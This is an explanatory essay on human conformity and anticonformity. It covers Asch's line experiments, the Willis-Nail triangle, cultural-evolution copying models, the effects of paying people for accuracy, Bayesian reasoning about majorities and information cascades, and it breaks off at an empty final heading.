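# Conformity and anticonformity under reward and punishment, in matters of fact and matters of taste

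## What counts as conforming, and what makes a task objective

Conformity is the tendency to bring one's choices or judgements into line with those of others. It became one of the best-known subjects in social psychology in the 1950s, when Solomon Asch found that some people will plainly misjudge the length of a line after hearing a group do so. Biologists and anthropologists took up the subject in the 1980s, because copying the majority affects which customs survive in a population. Economists have since run experiments with money at stake. People also avoid what most others choose (anticonformity), and sometimes they choose as they would have done anyway (independence). Which they do depends partly on the kind of question and partly on what they stand to gain or lose by their answer.

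Suppose you are a student in an experiment and have to say which airport had more passengers in 2014, Madrid or Miami. You lean towards Miami, without much confidence. You then see that, of five strangers who answered on their own, four said Madrid and one said Miami. Later you have to choose between two paintings of flowers in a vase, one by van Gogh and one by Renoir. You lean towards the Renoir, but four of the five strangers chose the van Gogh.

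Dvorak and Fischbacher (2024), in *Social Learning with Intrinsic Preferences*, put 174 students at the University of Konstanz in this position, ten times with knowledge questions and ten times with paintings. The airports and the flowers come from a closely related experiment by Dvorak, Fischbacher and Schmelz (2023), in *Incentives for Conformity and Anticonformity*. The answer to the airport question is Madrid, with 41.8 million passengers to 40.9 million. In both cases a majority of the same size disagrees with you, but it is much less clear whether you should give it the same weight.

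### Conformity as a change of choice

Dvorak and colleagues define conformity relative to a person's intrinsic preference, which is what the person would choose without information about others, and how strongly they would prefer it. You conform if you would have said Miami on your own but say Madrid because most others did. You anticonform if you would have taken the van Gogh on your own but take the Renoir because most people want the van Gogh. You are independent if you choose what you would have chosen on your own.

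Agreeing with the majority is therefore not enough to make someone a conformist. A student who liked the van Gogh all along, and picks it when four others do, is independent. So is a student with unusual taste who sticks to the Renoir, though someone who saw only the final choices might mistake this for anticonformity. To tell independence from conformity or anticonformity, an experimenter has to know or estimate what each student would have chosen alone.

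Whether someone is conforming or anticonforming also depends on the reference group. Nail, Di Domenico and MacDonald (2013), in *Proposal of a Double Diamond Model of Social Response*, give the example of a teenager who defies his parents and thereby conforms to his friends. They also separate public from private change. Someone who says "Madrid" aloud but still believes "Miami" has complied, while someone who now believes "Madrid" has undergone conversion. We cannot tell the two apart from a record of choices alone.

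### The Willis-Nail triangle

It is tempting to put all this on one line, with anticonformity at one end, conformity at the other and independence in the middle. The trouble is that conformists and anticonformists have something in common, which the line hides: both let the group determine what they do. In the early 1960s the psychologists Richard Crutchfield and Richard Willis each replaced the line with a triangle, and Paul Nail later developed Willis's version. Dvorak, Fischbacher and Schmelz (2020), in *Incentives for Conformity and Anticonformity*, an earlier version of their 2023 paper, use a simple form of it. Count how often a person changes towards the majority and how often the person changes away from it. Then:

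- horizontal position = rate of changes towards + rate of changes away
- vertical position = rate of changes towards − rate of changes away

When there are only two options, a person can move towards the majority only if they disagreed with it at first, and away from it only if they agreed. Each rate therefore covers only the trials on which the change it measures was possible.

Suppose a student, Anna, makes 40 choices. On 20 of them, the majority disagrees with the choice she would have made alone, and she switches to the majority's choice 8 times, a rate of 0.40. On the other 20, the majority agrees with the choice she would have made alone, and she switches away from it twice, a rate of 0.10. Her horizontal position is the sum of the two rates, 0.50, and her vertical position is the first rate minus the second, 0.30. Pure independence is at (0, 0), pure conformity at (1, 1) and pure anticonformity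 at (1, −1), so Anna is between independence and conformity, with slight anticonformity.

Ben switches at a rate of 0.40 in both directions. His vertical position is zero, the same as that of someone who never changes, so on a single line he would look independent. His horizontal position of 0.80 shows that he is not, but it does not show that he cares about the group, because he may just be careless. Random inconsistency adds about equally to both rates, which moves a person to the right without moving them up or down, so a high horizontal score needs to be checked against ordinary noise.

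The three corners are more than a drawing. Willis and Hollander (1963), in *An Experimental Study of Three Response Modes in Social Influence Situations*, had 36 students judge whether each of 100 lines was longer or shorter than a stated length (in fact every line matched it exactly). The students then saw a partner's supposed answers and could revise their own. One group learned from the feedback that the partner was right 90 per cent of the time, another that they themselves were, and a third that the partner was right only 10 per cent of the time. By the last 20 judgements the vertical scores were 0.60, 0.03 and −0.30. (The vertical score is the same as the one above. The horizontal score runs the other way, with high values for independence, and it is a product: the two rates of *not* changing, multiplied together. Anna would get 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54.)

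Willis and Hollander changed the rewards and instructions along with the feedback, so their experiment cannot show what reward did by itself. Students with the reliable partner pooled their points with him, while those whose partner was usually wrong competed against him. The experiment does show that anticonformity need not be rebellious, because when a partner is wrong nine times out of ten on a question with two answers, doing the opposite is the best way to be right.

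### Conformity as copying more than in proportion

Researchers in cultural evolution, who study how customs and techniques spread through populations, use the same word for something narrower. They compare a person's chance of choosing an option with the share of other people who chose it. Call that share *s*. In the standard formula, which *Decoding the Dynamics of Cultural Change* sets out step by step,

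chance of choosing the option = s^f / (s^f + (1 − s)^f)

where the exponent *f*, the social learning parameter, measures how strongly the person responds to the share. The formula is easier to read as betting odds. If four people in five chose the van Gogh, the odds in the group are 4 to 1, and the odds that the next person chooses it are 4 to 1 raised to the power *f*. The names in the table are those of Dvorak and Fischbacher.

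| *f* | Odds for the majority's option | Chance, when *s* = 0.8 | Name |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 16 to 1 | 0.94 | conformist social learning |
| 1 | 4 to 1 | 0.80 | linear social learning |
| 0.5 | 2 to 1 | 0.67 | nonconformist social learning |
| 0 | 1 to 1 | 0.50 | independence |
| −1 | 1 to 4 | 0.20 | anticonformity |

When *f* is above 1, plotting the chance against *s* gives an S-shaped curve, because the person copies minorities less, and majorities more, than in proportion to their size. The dividing line is 1 because of what happens when everyone in a large population copies in this way, round after round. With *f* = 2, a custom that 60 per cent of people follow rises to 69 per cent, then 84, then 96. With *f* = 1 it stays at 60. With *f* = 0.5 an 80 per cent majority shrinks to 67, then 59, and drifts towards an even split. Only an *f* above 1 eventually makes a group uniform and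 keeps it so, but a value as low as 1.1 is enough.

The two definitions of conformity can classify the same person in opposite ways. Someone with no preference between the paintings would pick the van Gogh half the time alone. If she picks it 67 per cent of the time after seeing that 80 per cent of others did, the majority has clearly influenced her, so she conforms by the change-of-choice definition. By the cultural-evolution definition she is a nonconformist learner, because 67 per cent is less than the majority's share. Efferson, Lalive and colleagues (2007), in *Conformists and Mavericks*, make this point using Asch's data. Asch's subjects erred about a third of the time, which looked like a lot of conformity because he compared them with people who judged the lines alone and almost never erred. But a third is low compared with the share of others in the room who had given the wrong answer,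 which was 100 per cent. Efferson and colleagues do not conclude that Asch's subjects were nonconformists, because the subjects could see the lines, and the experiment cannot separate the influence of what they saw from their response to the group.

The formula has the same limitation. It includes no information about the options, so it always puts an independent person at 50 per cent, even if she loves Renoir. Fuller models add her own preference and her prior beliefs about what others choose.

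Here, "nonconformist" means an *f* between 0 and 1, which is following the majority but less than in proportion to its size. Psychologists have often used "nonconformity" for any failure to agree with the group, which includes both independence and anticonformity. Biologists also use these terms inconsistently. *Decoding the Dynamics of Cultural Change* applies "non-conformist" to copying exactly in proportion, and *Foraging zebra finches (Taeniopygia guttata) are public information users rather than conformists* uses "anti-conformity" for learners who still favour the majority's option. Claidière, Bowler and Whiten (2012), in *Evidence for Weak or Linear Conformity but Not for Hyper-Conformity*, reserve "hyper-conformity" for following the majority more than in proportion. Because the labels vary, readers should compare results across these literatures by their curves.

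### Facts, tastes and reasons to follow

An objective task has an answer that is correct for everyone. The airport question is objective even if nobody in the room knows the answer. Dvorak and colleagues chose pairs so close that a typical student would be unsure. In a subjective task, the best choice depends on the chooser's taste. You can pick the Renoir and I can pick the van Gogh without either of us being wrong.

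This matters because people follow a majority for different reasons. *A Study of Normative and Informational Social Influences upon Individual Judgment* (Deutsch and Gerard, 1955) drew the distinction between informational and normative influence that the field still uses. Informational influence is following others because their choices are evidence about what is right. Normative influence is following them to meet their expectations, whether to be liked or rewarded or to avoid ridicule, disapproval or punishment. Deutsch and Gerard observed that an instrument that contradicts your estimate of a length can have an informational influence on you, but hardly a normative one.

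Deutsch and Gerard tried to separate normative from informational influence with Asch's line task, in which each student faced a unanimous wrong majority on 24 judgements. Students went along with the majority an average of 7.1 times when they sat face to face with the others, and 5.9 times when they sat behind partitions and answered by push-button. People who judged such lines alone made less than one error on average, so Deutsch and Gerard attributed most of the errors made behind partitions to informational influence. They probably overestimated its share slightly, because many students had not understood that their answers were anonymous.

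A third set of students also sat behind partitions, but the experimenters told them that they were a team, and that each member of the five most accurate teams out of twenty would win a pair of Broadway tickets. They went along with the error 12.5 times on average, so the reward for accuracy had doubled the mistakes. Seven of the fifteen said, unprompted, that they had felt obligated to the group, and Deutsch and Gerard read the result as normative influence. The experiment does not rule out informational influence, because the tickets might also have led students to believe that the others were trying harder and so were more worth copying.

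Informational influence also operates in matters of taste. Nöbel, Jacquet and colleagues (2022), in *Conformity in mate choice*, describe a tourist in South-east Asia who tries durian, a fruit with a dreadful smell, because everyone around her is eating it with pleasure. Their enjoyment is evidence about whether she will like it, though weaker evidence than it would be if everyone had the same tastes. Nöbel and colleagues also point to a case that is hard to classify as either informational or normative influence. Someone who watches others to learn how to avoid punishment is using information, but for a normative end. By the definitions above, this counts as normative influence because the motive is to avoid punishment.

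### Three incentives that are easy to confuse

"Reward" can mean several things in these experiments, and they give people different reasons to look at the majority.

When people are paid for being correct, other people's choices are useful to them only as evidence. Efferson and colleagues had players choose repeatedly between a red and a blue "technology", one of which paid about 38 units on average and the other about 30. Some players saw only what others had chosen. They earned nothing for matching those choices, so copying helped only if the others had found the better colour. Objective tasks don't always include this incentive. In the Konstanz experiments, the students earned no money for getting the airports right, but they knew they would see the correct answers afterwards.

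When people are paid for agreeing or differing, their payoff depends on whether their choices match those of others. In a coordination game, players do well by choosing the same thing as each other, whatever it is. In *What is the extent of a frequency-dependent social learning strategy space?*, Bellamy, McKay and colleagues (2022) had some participants play a game of this kind and others a "game against nature", where the payoff depends on the environment and one's own choice. A payment for being different gives players the opposite incentive, to avoid what most others choose.

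Being picked out by an evaluator is the least direct of the three. Dvorak, Fischbacher and Schmelz (2025) compare this situation to promotions and layoffs in *Strategic Conformity or Anti-Conformity to Avoid Punishment and Attract Reward*, the published version of their study. The evaluator is an outsider who sees what everyone in a group chose and selects one member, who gains or loses 10 euros. The group members have to guess how she will select. She might follow a homophily rule, rewarding someone who chose as she would have and punishing someone who did not, or a salience rule, picking whoever stands out.

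Agreeing with the group doesn't in itself earn a reward. If you and the five strangers all pick the van Gogh, an evaluator with a reward to give has no way to tell you apart, so your chance of getting it is one in six. If you alone pick the Renoir and she loves Renoir, you get the 10 euros under the homophily rule. The same rule can apply to the airports, where it also differs from pay for being correct, because an evaluator who thinks the answer is Miami will reward someone who said Miami, whether or not Miami is correct.

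## Group pressure on facts and opinions, 1951 to 2023

Early in the twentieth century, psychologists who wanted to show how groups influence people mostly asked about opinions and tastes. They recorded students' preferences, later told them the preferences of experts or of a large number of other students (which they had often invented), and then asked for their preferences again. Many students moved towards the majority. Edward Thorndike reported changing adults' aesthetic preferences this way, and other psychologists found that readers thought better or worse of a literary passage depending on whose name was on it.

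Solomon Asch, a psychologist at Swarthmore College in Pennsylvania, thought these results were suspiciously easy to get. In a 1955 article for *Scientific American*, he wondered whether the students had changed their minds or were giving the answers they thought good subjects should give. This is hard to know with matters of taste, because nobody can check whether you like a poem less than you did last week. Asch's own experiment used a question whose answer anyone could see.

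### Asch's lines

Asch published his first results in 1951 and a full report, *Studies of Independence and Conformity* (Asch, 1956), five years later. The report describes a student who arrives for an experiment in "visual discrimination" and finds a group of others waiting. They sit down, leaving him the second-to-last seat. The experimenter puts up two cards, one with a single line and the other with three numbered lines, one of which is the same length as the first. The students take turns calling out the number of the matching line.

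Everyone in the group except one subject is working for Asch. For two rounds everyone agrees, but on the third, everyone who speaks before the subject picks a line that is three quarters of an inch too long. Asch's helpers unanimously give a wrong answer on 12 of the 18 rounds, with errors of up to an inch and three quarters. They speak firmly, but they don't argue with the subject, stare at him or act surprised.

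Asch tested 123 white male students in this way at three colleges. On the 12 critical rounds, 36.8 per cent of their answers were wrong. Another 37 students wrote down their answers without hearing anyone else's, and got 0.7 per cent wrong. Individuals differed widely. Of the 123 students, 29 never made an error and 6 went along with the group all 12 times. The second half of the experiment repeated the first without a break, and the students made about as many errors in it.

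Textbooks have tended to report only one side of Asch's results. The British Psychological Society's magazine, The Psychologist, described a survey of 20 recent textbooks in which 16 mentioned that about 75 per cent of Asch's students gave in to the group at least once, but none mentioned that 95 per cent defied it at least once.

In interviews after the experiment, students gave several reasons for yielding. Some had quickly decided that they were wrong and the others right, which is informational influence. Others thought the disagreement revealed some defect in themselves, which they wanted to hide. Many went along even though they suspected that the others were just following the first speaker or were fooled by an optical illusion. Among those who stood firm, some had come to believe that the majority was right, but thought it their duty to report what they saw. These students changed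 their belief but not their answer, the reverse of the compliant person who says "Madrid" but believes "Miami".

Asch also varied the size of the group and whether it was unanimous. A single opponent hardly changed anyone's answers. People erred 13.6 per cent of the time against two opponents and 31.8 per cent against three, but larger majorities, up to 15, added little. If one other person in the room gave correct answers, errors fell to a quarter of their usual level.

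The students' errors dropped to 9 per cent when a dissenter chose the worst line on every round, although he was more wrong than the majority and gave them no reason to think their own answers were right. One explanation is that he made the student less conspicuous, so disagreeing became less embarrassing. But he also broke up an agreement that had seemed like strong evidence, since it is hard to dismiss seven people who independently see the same thing. Asch's variations therefore don't separate normative from informational influence. Deutsch and Gerard complained in 1955 that most investigators up to then, including Asch, had lumped the two together as "group" influence.

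Later experimenters mostly found less conformity than Asch had. *Culture and Conformity* (Bond and Smith, 1996) combined 133 studies of the line task from 17 countries. According to *The power of social influence* (Franzen and Mader, 2023), the average error rate in the 44 strict replications among them was 25 per cent. Bond and Smith found that conformity in the United States had declined since the 1950s, and that it tended to be higher in countries where people put more weight on the group relative to the individual. They also warned against reading much into any single replication, because with samples of the usual size, the margin of error around one of Asch's own averages was ten percentage points either way.

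### Why the lines can't reveal anticonformity

Asch called every correct answer on a critical round independent. But when the group picks a wrong line, a student who reports what he sees and a student who wants to be different from the group will both normally name the right one. The 63 per cent of answers that Asch counted as independent could therefore include some anticonformity, and there is no way to tell from the critical rounds how much.

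The other six rounds help a little. On these the group was right, so a determined anticonformist would have had to name a line that was plainly wrong. Asch counted three errors in 738 answers, which is fewer, in proportion, than the students who judged alone made on the same lines. In the terms of the Willis-Nail triangle, his students changed towards the majority at a rate of about 0.37 and away from it at a rate of almost zero. (Two of the six rounds came before the group had made any mistake, so they tell us less than the other four.)

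This rules out anticonformity strong enough to make people say something they can see is false, but not a milder wish to be different. Acting on that wish has no drawback when the group is wrong, but would make you look foolish when it is right. To detect it, an experimenter needs a question on which people are unsure or nearly indifferent, so that a small push can change their answer. Willis and Hollander's equal lines met this condition, as do comparisons of airports with nearly the same number of passengers.

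Even when the right answer is obvious, as in comparing the lengths of lines, a majority may occasionally provoke people into disagreeing with it. Bond and Smith mention a 1970 replication of Deutsch and Gerard's experiment in which Japanese students conformed less than the Americans in the original and showed some evidence of anticonformity. They suggest that this was because the majority were strangers, since another Japanese study found much more conformity among friends. Asch's results don't fit this explanation well. The students at his first college often knew the people in the majority but made the fewest errors of his three groups, though the differences could easily have been due to chance.

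### Opinions under pressure

Richard Crutchfield, one of the two psychologists who replaced the line between conformity and anticonformity with a triangle, brought research on group pressure back to matters of opinion. In 1953, a hundred men came to the Institute of Personality Assessment and Research for a three-day assessment of the qualities associated with success in their profession. *Conformity and character* (Crutchfield, 1955) used this programme to study who conforms. Instead of using actors, as Asch had, Crutchfield used an apparatus that showed the men what the others had supposedly answered. The men's own answers were anonymous.

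One of the statements was that free speech is "a privilege rather than a right", and that a society may suspend it whenever it feels threatened. Franzen and Mader recount that 19 per cent of 40 people agreed when they answered alone, and 58 per cent of 50 agreed when they believed the others had. On another question, the share who chose "subversive activities" as the country's most important problem rose from 12 to 48 per cent.

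These increases, of 39 and 36 percentage points, probably reflect a stronger effect than Asch's majority had on judgements of the lines, although the raw figures are almost identical. If 19 people in a hundred would have agreed with the free-speech statement anyway, only the other 81 could change towards the group, and at least 39 of them did, which is 48 per cent. The same calculation gives 41 per cent for subversive activities and 36 per cent for Asch's lines. The comparison is rough because the samples were small and there were only two opinion questions. Still, opinions moved at least as much as judgements of the lines even though nobody had to state an opinion aloud, and anonymity should weaken the fear of looking odd.

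In a 2018 experiment that Franzen and Mader also describe, Mallinson and Hatemi split 58 people into two groups. One group discussed a local political issue face to face, and the other read information that contradicted their view. After 30 to 45 minutes of discussion, 38 per cent had changed their opinion, compared with 8 per cent of those who had only read. People in the discussions heard reasons as well as how many others held each view, so the 38 per cent reflects both persuasion and conformity.

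### Rewards for agreeing and for disagreeing

None of these experimenters rewarded anyone for going along with the group. Some psychologists nevertheless explained conformity by the prospect of reward and the fear of punishment, and Asch objected that nobody had studied these processes directly. Students sometimes searched the experimenter's face for a reaction. Asch supposed that the experimenter's presence could encourage independence, because he wanted accurate answers, but could also make dissent harder, because he was an authority.

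Experiments with explicit rewards followed in the 1960s, some of them run by the Canadian psychologist Norman Endler. In a later study, *The effects of reinforcement and social approval on conforming behaviour*, Endler, Minden and North (1973) tested 72 male and 72 female students on an apparatus that showed them an invented group consensus. They reinforced one group for agreeing with the consensus, another for disagreeing, and a third not at all. Students reinforced for agreeing conformed most, followed by those who received no reinforcement and then those reinforced for disagreeing.

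The students had also filled in a measure of how much they needed other people's approval. Those with a high need conformed only slightly more than those with a low need, so Endler and colleagues concluded that the reinforcement mattered more than the need for approval.

The students may have conformed or anticonformed because of what the reinforcement taught them about the group, and not only because they were rewarded for it. The labels for the reinforced groups, "true-agree" and "true-disagree", suggest that the reinforcement consisted of telling students that an answer was correct. A student who keeps hearing that she was right to disagree has good reason to stop trusting the others, as Willis and Hollander's students did when their partner was usually wrong.

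The other difficulty is that people can conform less without anticonforming, so ranking the three groups by how much they conformed can't show whether reinforcement for disagreeing led anyone to choose against the group.

### Paying people to be right

Paying for correct answers avoids some of this ambiguity, because the payment doesn't depend on whether anyone agrees with the group. Baron, Vandello and Brunsman (1996), in *The Forgotten Variable in Conformity Research*, found that it can either reduce or increase conformity, depending on how hard the question is. You might expect a reduction, since people with money at stake should take more care and rely less on strangers.

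Their task resembled an eyewitness identification. Participants saw a photograph of one person and then a line-up of four people, from which they had to pick out the person they had just seen, who might be wearing different clothes. Two actors answered first and gave the same wrong answer. Open Textbooks for Hong Kong's *The Importance of the Task* (2016) gives the details of the two-by-two design:

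- **Difficulty.** In the easy version, participants saw the first photograph for five seconds and the line-up for ten. In the hard version they had half a second and one second.
- **Importance.** Half the participants learned that the task was an important measure of eyewitness ability and that the most accurate would win $20. The other half heard that it was only a pilot study.

The first experiment had 90 participants. On the easy task without the prize, they went along with the actors about as often as Asch's students had with the majority. The prize cut conformity by about half, to 15 per cent, according to Franzen and Mader. On the hard task, participants who could win the prize conformed more than those who could not. Because the actors were always wrong, the reward for accuracy made these participants less accurate. Baron and colleagues found the same in a second experiment.

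Each of the four conditions had only about 22 of the 90 participants, so the exact sizes of these effects are uncertain. The experimenters also changed more than the money. Wright, Memon and colleagues note in *When Eyewitnesses Talk* that participants in the important condition believed the police and courts would use the results. The experiment therefore shows what happens when accuracy matters more, but it can't isolate the effect of the $20.

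Both results make sense if people want to be right and also find it awkward to disagree. Wright and colleagues describe the first part of this as weighing the cost of disagreeing against the cost of being wrong, and the second as judging whether you or the other person is more likely to be right. We can put the two together in a formula. Let *p* be the chance that your own answer is right, *q* the chance that the others' answer is right, and *v* the value to you of being right. Let *b* stand for everything else that favours agreeing, such as avoiding embarrassment, less anything that favours sticking to your own answer, such as pride. You follow the others if

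v × (q − p) + b > 0

Suppose that on the easy task you are 95 per cent sure of your answer and give the group's answer a 5 per cent chance. Being right is worth 50 cents to you for its own sake, and you would pay 60 cents to avoid the embarrassment of disagreeing. Your net gain from conforming is 0.50 × (−0.90) + 0.60 = 0.15, so you go along with an answer you think is wrong. If someone offers you another dollar for being right, the net gain becomes 1.50 × (−0.90) + 0.60 = −0.75, so you give your own answer.

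On the hard task, you barely glimpse the face. You give your own answer a 40 per cent chance of being right and theirs 60 per cent, but the pride of sticking to your own answer is worth 15 cents to you. Without the extra dollar, your expected gain from copying them is 0.50 × 0.20 − 0.15 = −0.05 dollars, so you stick to your answer. With it, the gain is 1.50 × 0.20 − 0.15 = 0.15 dollars, so you copy them. In both cases the dollar increases the weight you put on being right, which makes you more independent when you trust your own answer more and more conformist when you trust theirs more.

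Research on eyewitnesses supports the idea that people adjust *p* and *q* sensibly. In one experiment that Wright and colleagues review, pairs of people looked at the same pictures, but some believed they had seen them for half as long as their partner, and others for twice as long. Those who thought they had had less time were more likely to believe their partner. In another experiment, students picked a thief from a line-up and learned how many other witnesses had made the same choice. Agreement made them more certain if the other witnesses were police officers, but made no difference if they were schoolchildren, whose memories students don't trust. Witnesses go along with each other in private as well as in public, which embarrassment alone would not explain.

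Bhanot and Williamson (2020), in *Financial Incentives and Herding*, tested payment on questions where most people are unsure. They ran two online experiments, in which 391 people answered 60 multiple-choice trivia questions. The plan for the second experiment, which they registered as *Task Importance and Herd Behavior* (2019), sets out how it worked. Participants first answered all the questions alone and rated their confidence in each answer. A week later they answered the same questions again, but this time the screen reminded them of their earlier answer and showed the most popular one. A correct answer was now worth $0, $1, $2 or $3, and the amount varied at random from question to question. (To limit the cost, the experimenters paid for only one randomly chosen question at each level.)

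This design has an advantage over Asch's and Baron's. Because participants had already answered alone, Bhanot and Williamson could count actual changes towards the majority's answer. They could also compare the same person's answers with and without payment. People switched to the popular answer more often when they were paid for correct answers, but the effect was small, about 3 percentage points in the first experiment according to the registered plan.

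Bhanot and Williamson conclude that people rely less on their own judgement when more is at stake. This is plausible and agrees with Baron and colleagues' results on their hard task, but some of the effect could have another explanation. If the popular answer to a question is also correct, a person who thinks harder for $3, or looks the answer up, will switch to it without copying anybody. Participants had to promise not to look anything up, and the experimenters threatened to withhold payment from anyone whose clicks or answering times looked suspicious, but these measures could not stop people from thinking harder.

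### Lines, money and politics in Bern

Franzen and Mader, two sociologists at the University of Bern, combined line judgments, payment and political opinions in one experiment in the spring of 2021. They recruited 210 people on campus and analysed the answers of 202, after dropping four who had failed an attention check, three who had seen through the experiment and one whose gender didn't fit their two categories. Each participant sat in the fifth of six seats, among five actors. The group judged ten sets of lines aloud, and on six of them the actors all gave the same wrong answer.

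All participants received 20 Swiss francs for coming, and a randomly chosen half earned an extra franc for each correct answer. Those who earned nothing extra gave wrong answers on 33 per cent of the six critical rounds, close to Asch's 36.8 per cent. Those paid for correct answers were wrong 25 per cent of the time. The difference was statistically significant overall, but not on four of the six rounds taken separately.

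Franzen and Mader think their finding casts doubt on the earlier experiments in which payment increased conformity. I see no conflict, since

 matching two lines is much easier than recognising a face after half a second, and on easy questions Baron and colleagues also found that payment reduced conformity. The size of the payment may matter too. One franc was not much to set against contradicting five people aloud, and Franzen and Mader leave open whether a larger sum would remove the effect altogether. Other experiments suggest that it also matters whether people earn the money individually or as a group.

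The participants also completed tests of intelligence, self-esteem, need for approval and five broad personality traits. Only openness clearly predicted who would resist the group. Franzen and Mader measured it with just two questions, and they want the result replicated before anyone relies on it.

After judging the lines, the same groups answered five yes-or-no questions about Swiss politics. The actors again all gave the same answer to each question, and whether a participant heard them say yes or no was random. The table shows the percentage of participants who said yes.

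| Should this group have more power or freedom? | Actors said yes | Actors said no | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal government | 27 | 3 | 23 |
| Trade unions | 72 | 29 | 43 |
| Employers' association | 44 | 6 | 38 |
| Citizens | 81 | 33 | 48 |
| Companies | 46 | 8 | 38 |

(The first gap is 23 because of rounding.) The average gap is 38 points, which Franzen and Mader call a conformity rate of 38 per cent. Nobody answered the political questions alone, so this figure may not be comparable with the 33 per cent for lines.

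If students who lean towards yes and those who lean towards no are equally easy to sway, the rate at which students give in to a group equals the gap between the percentage who say yes when the group says yes and the percentage who say yes when it says no. Suppose that 40 students in a hundred would say yes if they answered alone, and that 40 per cent of students give in whenever the group contradicts them. If the group says yes, 24 of the other 60 join the 40, making 64. If the group says no, 16 of the 40 give in, leaving 24. The gap is 40 points, and it would be the same however many students would have said yes alone.

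So political opinions drew at least as much conformity as fairly obvious facts, as they had in Crutchfield's experiment. This is probably because participants could see the lines but, as Franzen and Mader point out, may rarely have thought about the powers of the employers' association. We therefore can't tell from this comparison whether people resist a group because a question has a correct answer or because it is easy. Political opinions are also a doubtful stand-in for taste. Someone who wonders whether trade unions should have more power may well think that there is a right answer and that other people know more about it, which is less likely for someone choosing between a Renoir and a van Gogh.

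The gap can also hide anticonformity. Suppose that, among the same hundred students, 50 per cent of those the group contradicts give in, and 10 per cent of those it agrees with change their answer. If the group says yes, 36 of the 40 students whose own answer is yes keep it and 30 of the other 60 join them, making 66. If the group says no, 20 of the 40 still say yes and 6 of the other 60 switch to yes, making 26. The gap is again 40 points (50 minus 10), because it gives only the vertical position in the Willis-Nail triangle, not the horizontal one. A gap of 38 points could therefore come from a group with no anticonformists or from one with a fair number of them.

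## Why the majority is worth copying when an answer is correct, 1985 to 2022

Conformity looks like a failing in most of the group-pressure experiments because the experimenter arranged for the majority to be wrong. But five strangers who separately answer a question about airports have not usually been told to give a wrong answer. If you know little about airports, you will do better by taking their answers into account than by ignoring them. The benefit depends on how many of them there are, how often they are right, and whether they made up their own minds.

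### How much a majority tells you

Suppose that everyone, including you, has a 60 per cent chance of getting the question about Madrid and Miami right, and that people answer independently. You think the answer is Miami, but then learn that two other people said Madrid.

If Madrid is correct, they were both right and you were wrong, which had a chance of 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.144. If Miami is correct, they were both wrong and you were right, which had a chance of 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.096. If you had no other reason to favour either airport, the odds on Madrid are 144 to 96, or 3 to 2, so it is correct with probability 0.6. Changing your answer to Madrid therefore improves your chance of being correct, even though you trust yourself as much as you trust each of them.

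This is an application of Bayes' rule, and there is a shortcut. Each answer of "Madrid" multiplies the odds on Madrid by 0.6/0.4 = 1.5, and each answer of "Miami" divides them by 1.5. Counting your own answer with the rest,

odds on Madrid = 1.5^(number who say Madrid − number who say Miami)

If you said Miami and four of five others said Madrid, Madrid leads by four answers to two. The odds that Madrid is correct are 1.5² = 2.25 to 1, a probability of about 0.69. If eight of ten others said Madrid, the share is the same, but Madrid now leads by five answers instead of two, and the probability is 0.88.

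Giving in to the majority isn't always the better choice. If you get 80 per cent of such questions right, your own answer favours Miami by 4 to 1, while the five strangers' answers together favour the alternative by only 1.5³, or about 3.4 to 1. Miami is therefore still more likely to be right, but only slightly.

A majority is also more reliable than the people in it. If five people are each right 60 per cent of the time, the majority will be right about 68 per cent of the time. With 25 people the figure is 85 per cent. Mathematicians call this Condorcet's jury theorem.

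Efferson and colleagues stress that the same arithmetic makes the majority less accurate than an individual when people are right less than half the time. If each of the five is right only 40 per cent of the time, the majority is right about 32 per cent of the time, so you would do better to copy one of them at random. Questions that most people get wrong are not rare. Many people believe that Sydney is the capital of Australia, for example, and asking more people won't help.

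### When people copy one another

The calculation also assumed that people answer independently. If three of the four strangers who said Madrid were only repeating the fourth, you have learned the opinions of two people, not five. Those two opinions are split between Madrid and Miami, so your own view makes Miami the more likely answer again. Some of Asch's students had noticed this problem, suspecting that the others were just following the first speaker.

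Independence can break down even when everyone is sensible and honest. Suppose people answer aloud in turn, and the first two say Madrid because they believe it. The third privately favours Miami, but like you at the start, she has two answers against her one, so she says Madrid. The fourth realises that she would have said Madrid whatever she thought, so he learns nothing from her answer. He too has only the first two answers to weigh against his own opinion, so he says Madrid, as does everyone after him.

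In what economists call an information cascade, people copy the answers given before theirs, so a hundred identical answers may contain no more evidence than the first two. If each person's private opinion is right 60 per cent of the time, and people follow their own opinion when the evidence is evenly balanced, the cascade will settle on the wrong answer about 31 per cent of the time, however many people answer. If 101 people answered independently, the majority would be wrong only about 2 per cent of the time.

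Anderson and Holt (1997), in *Information Cascades in the Laboratory*, produced cascades with two urns. They chose one urn without revealing which, showed each participant a draw from it in private, and asked the participants to guess the urn in turn, paying them for correct guesses. Cascades formed in most rounds in which the earlier guesses were lopsided enough to outweigh a person's own draw.

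Each person in a cascade is choosing reasonably. If the first two people agree, the third raises her chance of being right from 60 to 69 per cent by copying them instead of relying on her own opinion. But her choice then doesn't reveal her own opinion, which could have helped the people after her.

### Conformist transmission

Similar arithmetic explains why a tendency to copy the majority might have evolved. Suppose that 60 per cent of the people in a valley use the better of two farming techniques, and a newcomer can't tell which is better. If she copies in proportion to what she sees (*f* = 1), which amounts to copying one person at random, she gets the better technique 60 per cent of the time. If she looks at five people and always does what most of them do, she gets it 68 per cent of the time. An intermediate response, with *f* = 2, gets it 64 per cent of the time. As long as it is easy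 to observe five people, natural selection should favour an S-shaped response over a proportional one.

Boyd and Richerson (1985), in *Culture and the Evolutionary Process*, called this kind of learning conformist transmission. Their model, as Efferson and colleagues set it out, uses a parameter *D* instead of the exponent *f*. When *D* is between 0 and 1, we can think of it as the chance that a person simply joins the majority of those she observes. Otherwise she copies one of them at random. With *D* = 0 she copies in proportion, and with *D* = 1 she always follows the majority. (A negative *D* means that she leans away from the majority, compared with copying in proportion.)

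Conformist transmission amplifies whatever is already common, good or bad. If only 40 per cent of people use the better technique, conformist copying alone will make it die out. Copying the majority is therefore worthwhile only if something else keeps the better technique in the majority, which in these models is usually trial and error. If people occasionally try both techniques and are slightly more likely to keep the better one, the majority will tend to be right, and conformists can benefit from everyone's experiments without repeating them. Copying the majority is especially useful to someone who has just moved from a place where a different technique works best.

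Conformity can also hold back inventions, because every invention starts out in the minority. A conformist with *f* = 2 who sees a technique that 10 per cent of people use has only about a 1 per cent chance of adopting it. Some modellers have concluded that selection should work against conformity because it stops a culture from accumulating improvements. The theory does not settle how conformist people should be, since that depends on how often the environment changes and how good people are at learning for themselves.

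### Conformists and mavericks

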